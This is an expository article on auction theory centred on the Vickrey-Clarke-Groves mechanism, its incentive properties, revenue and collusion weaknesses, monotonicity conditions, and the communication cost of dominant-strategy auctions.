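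In the example with two ad slots, the DSIC payment of 320 for the top slot equals the value the winner's rivals lose because she takes part. Without her, their clicks would be worth 8 · 100 + 2 · 80 = 960 to them. With her, they get 80 clicks worth 8 · 80 = 640.

Vickrey used this principle in 1961 for a public agency that buys and sells identical goods. *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (Clarke, 1971) applied it to goods that everybody shares, and *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) applied it to a company whose head relies on reports from division managers. Clarke and Groves did not know of each other's work or Vickrey's, according to *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* (Tideman and Tullock, 1976). Economists call the general rule the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism.

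### Why truthful reports are best

Let a be an outcome, such as a complete list of who gets which items. Participant i has a true value vᵢ(a) for each outcome, and each participant j reports a value wⱼ(a). The seller chooses the outcome a* with the highest total of reported values. Participant i then pays

pᵢ = Mᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ(a*),

where Mᵢ is the highest total the others could have had without her. Her utility is therefore

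vᵢ(a*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ(a*) − Mᵢ.

Her report can't change Mᵢ, so it affects her payoff only through the choice of a*. She wants the outcome that maximizes vᵢ(a) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ(a). The seller chooses that outcome if she reports vᵢ, so no other report can give her a higher payoff.

In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom add, without proof, that no other report is always best, so truthful reporting is weakly dominant.

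### A sale of two items

Suppose a seller has two items, A and B. Cara values the pair at 10 and has no use for one item alone. Ann values A at 7, and Ben values B at 6. If all three report truthfully, Ann and Ben win, because 7 + 6 is more than 10.

| Bidder | Best total for the others without this bidder | Others' total in the actual outcome | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Ben | 10 | 7 | 3 |
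| Cara | 13 | 13 | 0 |

Ann would win with any bid above 4, so she pays her threshold price, as in a sale of one item.

The seller receives 7, although Cara offered 10. She could offer him 8 for the pair afterwards, and both would be better off. Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, calls such a payment too low for the result to be stable. The outcome lies outside the core, the set of outcomes that no group including the seller could improve on by trading among themselves.

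The seller's revenue falls when the winners bid more. As long as Ann's and Ben's bids add up to more than 10 and neither exceeds 10, the seller receives 20 minus their sum. If both bid 10, he gets nothing, even though three people have each offered him 10. Ausubel and Milgrom consider this risk of low revenue reason enough to reject VCG for most practical uses.

The seller can't solve the problem by charging Ann and Ben 10 between them. By Holmström's theorem, VCG is the only DSIC rule that always achieves the highest total value with no payments to or from losers, if values can vary smoothly down to zero. Selling both items as a single lot would raise 10 if all three bidders offered 10. But with the original values, Cara would get both items for 7, so the seller would earn no more than before and the total value would fall from 13 to 10.

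He could also give up dominant strategies. *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2001) describes a rising-price auction that ends in the core if everyone bids straightforwardly. Ann and Ben would then pay at least 10 in total, but each would be tempted to bid less and let the other pay more.

### Losing bidders who gain by lying together

In a second-price auction for one item, colluding bidders gain only if they include the two with the highest values. Under VCG, even bidders who would lose if everyone were truthful can gain by colluding. Suppose Ann values A at only 3 and Ben values B at only 2. If everyone is truthful, Cara wins and pays 5. But if Ann and Ben both bid 10, they win and pay nothing.

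One person can do the same by registering under two names. A bidder who values A at 3 and B at 2 would lose to Cara under one name, but could take both items for free by entering a bid of 10 under each of two names. The proof of dominance doesn't rule this out, because it compares only the reports a bidder can make under one name.

VCG can also discourage useful mergers. With the original values, Ann and Ben pay 7 in total as separate bidders, but they would pay 10 as a single firm. They would therefore merge before the auction only if the merger added more than 3 to the value of the items.

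All these problems arise because Cara wants only the pair. If she valued each item separately at 5, Ann and Ben would each pay 5, and the seller would receive 10. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that the problems can't occur if every bidder regards the items as substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one item never makes her want less of another. Cara violates this condition in the original example because she loses interest in B when A becomes too expensive. With even one bidder like her, the problems occur for some values of the other bidders.

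The condition holds for ad slots when each advertiser takes at most one. In 2007, Rothkopf knew of no general VCG auction in commercial use, but Facebook later adopted one for its ads.

### Other practical objections

Some of Rothkopf's thirteen objections also apply to a single item. Suppose one bidder's value is spread evenly between 0 and 10 and the other's between 5 and 10. When the first bidder's value is below 5, she can't beat a truthful rival, so she will stay away if bidding costs her even a cent. Rothkopf calculates that the seller's average revenue then falls from 4.58 to 3.33. A reserve price of 5 would protect the seller, but only if he knew the second bidder's range.

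Truthful bidding is also not dominant when a bidder can buy the same thing elsewhere. Suppose a concrete maker values a ton of sand at $1,000 and can bid for one in a second-price auction on Monday or in another on Tuesday. Her best bid on Monday depends on how much competition she expects on Tuesday.

With several items, a bidder may need to report a value for every package, which means 1,023 values for 10 items and more than a million for 20, although bidders can sometimes describe their values more briefly. The seller then has to find the best allocation, and find it again with each winner left out in turn to set the payments. No known method does this quickly in every large case, and if the seller settles for an approximate answer, truthful reporting may no longer be a dominant strategy. Ausubel and Milgrom point out that other auctions with package bids have worked for school milk in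 Chile and bus routes in London, so complexity can't fully explain why VCG is rare.

Budget limits cause more problems in a sale of several items than in a sale of one, where a bidder can bid the smaller of her value and her budget. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, a company values each of two identical licences at $1 billion but can't bid more than $1.2 billion in total. A second company bids $800 million for one licence. A third either bids $1.1 billion for one licence or doesn't bid.

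| Third company's bid | First company's best result | Bid for a single licence that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Two licences for $800 million | Below $400 million |
| $1.1 billion | One licence for $800 million | Above $800 million |

In both cases, the first company also bids $1.2 billion for the pair. It can afford what it would pay in either case, but it has no dominant strategy because no single bid is best in both.

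Bidders may also think the prices are unfair. Suppose one bidder bids 12 for one of two identical items and 13 for both, while another bids 12 for one and 20 for both. Each wins one item, but the first bidder pays 8 and the second pays 1.

Rothkopf says the most important objection depends on the sale. A large gap between bid and price could cause a scandal when a government sells a valuable asset, but hardly matter in a routine purchase with many suppliers. He also accepts that VCG can be a useful approximation, and that bidding software might avoid some of the problems.

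### Public decisions and the budget

VCG can also settle a choice that affects everyone. In an example from Tideman and Tullock, three voters choose between two options. Voter 1 would pay $30 and voter 3 would pay $40 to have A instead of B, while voter 2 would pay $60 to have B instead of A. A wins by $70 to $60. Without voter 1, B would have won by $60 to $40, so she pays the difference of $20. Voter 3 pays $30 for the same reason. Voter 2 pays nothing, because he did not change the result.

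The $50 can't simply go back to the voters. If they shared it equally, voter 2 could gain by claiming that B was worth $69 to him. A would still win, but the other two would pay $29 and $39, and voter 2's third of the total would rise by $6. Tideman and Tullock conclude that the money must be wasted or given to people who don't vote. They add that with more than about 100 voters, equal sharing would do little harm, since one vote seldom changes the result and most decisions would raise no money.

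When the project has a cost, Clarke assigns everyone a share of it in advance. The contributions then always cover the cost, and usually exceed it. People may have to pay when nothing gets built. Suppose a bridge costs 90, three people have shares of 30 each, and they value it at 0, 50 and 35. Their values total 85, which is less than the cost, so they don't build it. Without the first person's report, the other two would have built it and gained 20 and 5, so she pays 25, the total gain they lost. In *A Solution to the Public Good Provision Problem*, Fryxell objects that nobody should pay if nothing is produced. He proposes another strategy-proof and efficient rule, whose budget comes close to balancing in a large population.

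Markets with both buyers and sellers have the opposite problem. Suppose a seller values an item at 4 and a buyer values it at 10. The buyer pays 4, which is what the seller loses by giving up the item, and the seller receives 10, which is what the item is worth to the buyer. Somebody else has to supply the missing 6. Vickrey thought this subsidy so expensive that he doubted the full scheme could ever be justified. Rothkopf notes that no other fully efficient procedure needs a smaller subsidy, but that a slightly inefficient one might do better once the harm from raising taxes is counted.

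### Why voting is harder than selling

Without payments, truthful rules are much rarer. Majority voting between two options is DSIC, because voting for the option one likes less can only help it win. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that use no lottery, can produce at least three outcomes, and let people rank those outcomes in any way. Among these rules, only dictatorships, which always pick one particular person's favourite, make truthful ranking a dominant strategy for everyone.

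A second example from Tideman and Tullock shows what payments change.

| Voter | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | $60 | $20 |
| 3 | $40 | 0 | $50 |
| Total | $90 | $80 | $70 |

Suppose each voter names one option, the option with the most votes wins, and A wins any tie. If all three voters name their favourites, A wins. Voter 2 likes A least, so he does better by naming C, which then wins with two votes. Under VCG, he could also make C win by claiming it is worth $45 to him. But the others value A at $90 in total and C at $50, so he would pay $40 for a change worth $20 to him.

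The theorem doesn't apply to auctions because an auction's outcome includes the payments, and there are limits on how bidders can rank such outcomes. Every bidder prefers to pay less, and in the standard model she also doesn't care which rival gets an item she doesn't win.

Even with payments, the choice of rules is narrow. *Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation* (Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues, 2006) cites a 1979 theorem by Kevin Roberts for cases where people can have any values for the outcomes. In these cases, a DSIC rule without lotteries must give each person a fixed weight and each outcome a fixed bonus, then choose the outcome with the highest sum of weighted values plus its bonus. VCG uses equal weights and no bonuses.

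Auctions allow more rules than this, because each bidder cares only about what she gets herself. For example, a seller could square a small firm's bid before comparing it with a large firm's, so that the small firm's bid of 6 beats the large firm's bid of 30. No fixed weights and bonuses would reproduce this rule's choice of winner for all bids. But the rule is monotone, so it is DSIC if winners pay their threshold prices.

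### What replaces monotonicity

With one item, a rule can be DSIC exactly when raising a bid never lowers the chance of winning. With several items, a bidder can raise some values more than others, so "a higher bid" no longer has a clear meaning. The condition for DSIC instead depends on how much she values one result compared with another.

Suppose a bidder's report changes from v to v′ while the others' reports stay fixed, and her result changes from a to b. The rule is weakly monotone if, in every such case,

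v′(b) − v′(a) ≥ v(b) − v(a).

A change in her report can move her from a to b only if her value for b has not fallen relative to her value for a.

Every DSIC rule has this property, and the proof uses the same two comparisons as with one item. With the other bids fixed, let a be the outcome when a bidder reports values v, and b the outcome when she reports v′. The price of b must exceed the price of a by at least v(b) − v(a), or a bidder with values v would gain by reporting v′. It can exceed it by at most v′(b) − v′(a), or a bidder with values v′ would gain by reporting v. Therefore v′(b) − v′(a) must be at least v(b) − v(a).

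A rule can fail the test even when both of a bidder's values rise. Suppose she gets item A if she values A at 7 and B at 6, but gets B if she values A at 9 and B at 7. She values A at 1 more than B in the first case and 2 more in the second, yet the rule moves her from A to B. For truthful reporting to be best, A would have to cost at most 1 more than B in the first case and at least 2 more in the second.

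Weak monotonicity isn't always enough for dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example with three possible sets of values and three outcomes, which can be thought of as getting nothing, a small package or a large one.

| Possible buyer | Value of small package | Value of large package | The rule gives her |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55 | 70 | Nothing |
| Second | 60 | 85 | Small package |
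| Third | 40 | 75 | Large package |

Every pair of buyers passes the test. If the buyer who gets nothing pays nothing, the small package must cost at least 55, or the first buyer would claim to be the second. The large package must cost at least 25 more, or the second buyer would claim to be the third. The large package must therefore cost at least 80, but the third buyer will pay only 75.

Jean-Charles Rochet's 1987 condition, cyclic monotonicity, catches cases that checking pairs of reports misses, because it applies to chains of reports of any length. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that checking pairs is enough if the rule uses no lottery and the set of possible values is large enough. In an auction of different items, for instance, the set is large enough if bidders can have any values for packages as long as adding an item never lowers a package's value. They also show that checking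 pairs may not be enough when the rule uses lotteries.

### The revenue gap

With one item and independent values, requiring dominant strategies does not lower the seller's maximum revenue, but with two items it can. *On Solutions for the Maximum Revenue Multi-item Auction* (Yao, 2016) gives an example with two buyers who each value each item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, independently, and value the pair at the sum. Selling the items separately earns 3 on average. The best DSIC auction earns 3.125, and the best Bayesian incentive-compatible auction earns 3.1875, or 2% more than the DSIC auction.

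In the best DSIC auction for two items, A and B, if one buyer values both items at 1, the seller offers the other buyer the pair for 3. Otherwise, the seller charges 2 for each item. If both buyers value A at 2 and B at 1, B stays unsold because neither buyer will pay 2 for it.

The Bayesian auction sells B for 1 in that case, and A for 1 when the values are reversed. This adds 0.125 to average revenue, but it gives a buyer who values both items at 2 a reason to understate one of them. If her rival values A at 2 and B at 1, she can report the same values, get each item half the time and gain 0.50 on average. If the rival's values are reversed, she must understate A instead to gain.

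Under DSIC, truthful reporting must be best for the bidder even if she knows which of these two rivals she faces, so the seller must leave her a gain of 0.50 against each. This costs him 0.125 on average, which is all the revenue from the extra sales. Under the Bayesian condition, she must choose her lie without knowing her rival's values, and either lie works against only one of the two. The seller can then leave her 0.25 against each, which costs him half as much.

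For two items with independent values drawn from the same two numbers, Yao proves that the best DSIC and Bayesian auctions earn the same revenue if and only if selling the items separately maximizes revenue. In the example, this happens once the higher value reaches 3. He had shown earlier that the best Bayesian revenue never exceeds a fixed multiple of the best DSIC revenue.

### The cost of communication

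VCG is DSIC when all bidders submit sealed reports, but with 30 items a full report could contain more than a billion values. When the items are substitutes, the seller can find the best allocation and the VCG payments with far less information by asking bidders a sequence of questions. The number of bits required grows only polynomially with the number of items.

Bidders who hear each other's answers can react to them, as in the auction where bidders announce their bids in turn, so truthful answers form only an ex post equilibrium. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that making truthful answers dominant requires an exponential amount of communication, even with two bidders. The substitutes condition therefore removes the revenue objection to VCG but not the communication objection. Their proofs assume that all messages are public, and how much private messages to the seller would help remains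 an open question.

When a seller has m identical items and each additional item is worth less to a bidder than the one before, maximizing total value in an ex post equilibrium takes only a power of log m bits of communication. Doing so with dominant strategies takes at least on the order of m · log m bits. Dobzinski and colleagues give a dominant-strategy rule that avoids most of this communication by accepting a total value within 1%, or any other chosen margin, of the highest possible.

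They could not say whether the same was possible for different items that are substitutes. In October 2026, Qiu answered in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* that it is not, at least for rules without lotteries under which truthful bidders never lose money and the seller never pays them. If communication grows no faster than a power of m, the best possible total value can exceed what such a rule achieves by a factor that grows at least in proportion to (m / log m)^(1/7). This bound grows slowly, doubling only when m / log m rises 128-fold, but it rules out guaranteeing any fixed percentage of the best possible total value in large sales.

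The proof relies on the possibility that rivals could reward one message and punish another. If Alice speaks first, Bob could plan to help her after a false message and hurt her after the true one. A DSIC rule can prevent this only by guaranteeing Alice a good result whatever Bob does, or by making Bob commit before he learns what she said. Either way, the seller can make less use of her answer when choosing what to ask next.

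Lotteries help somewhat. Qiu gives a rule for two bidders who gain less from an extra item the more they already have. The rule is DSIC for every random draw, needs little communication and guarantees about 62% of the highest total value. But he proves that no such rule can guarantee 99.99% without exponential communication, even when the items are substitutes.
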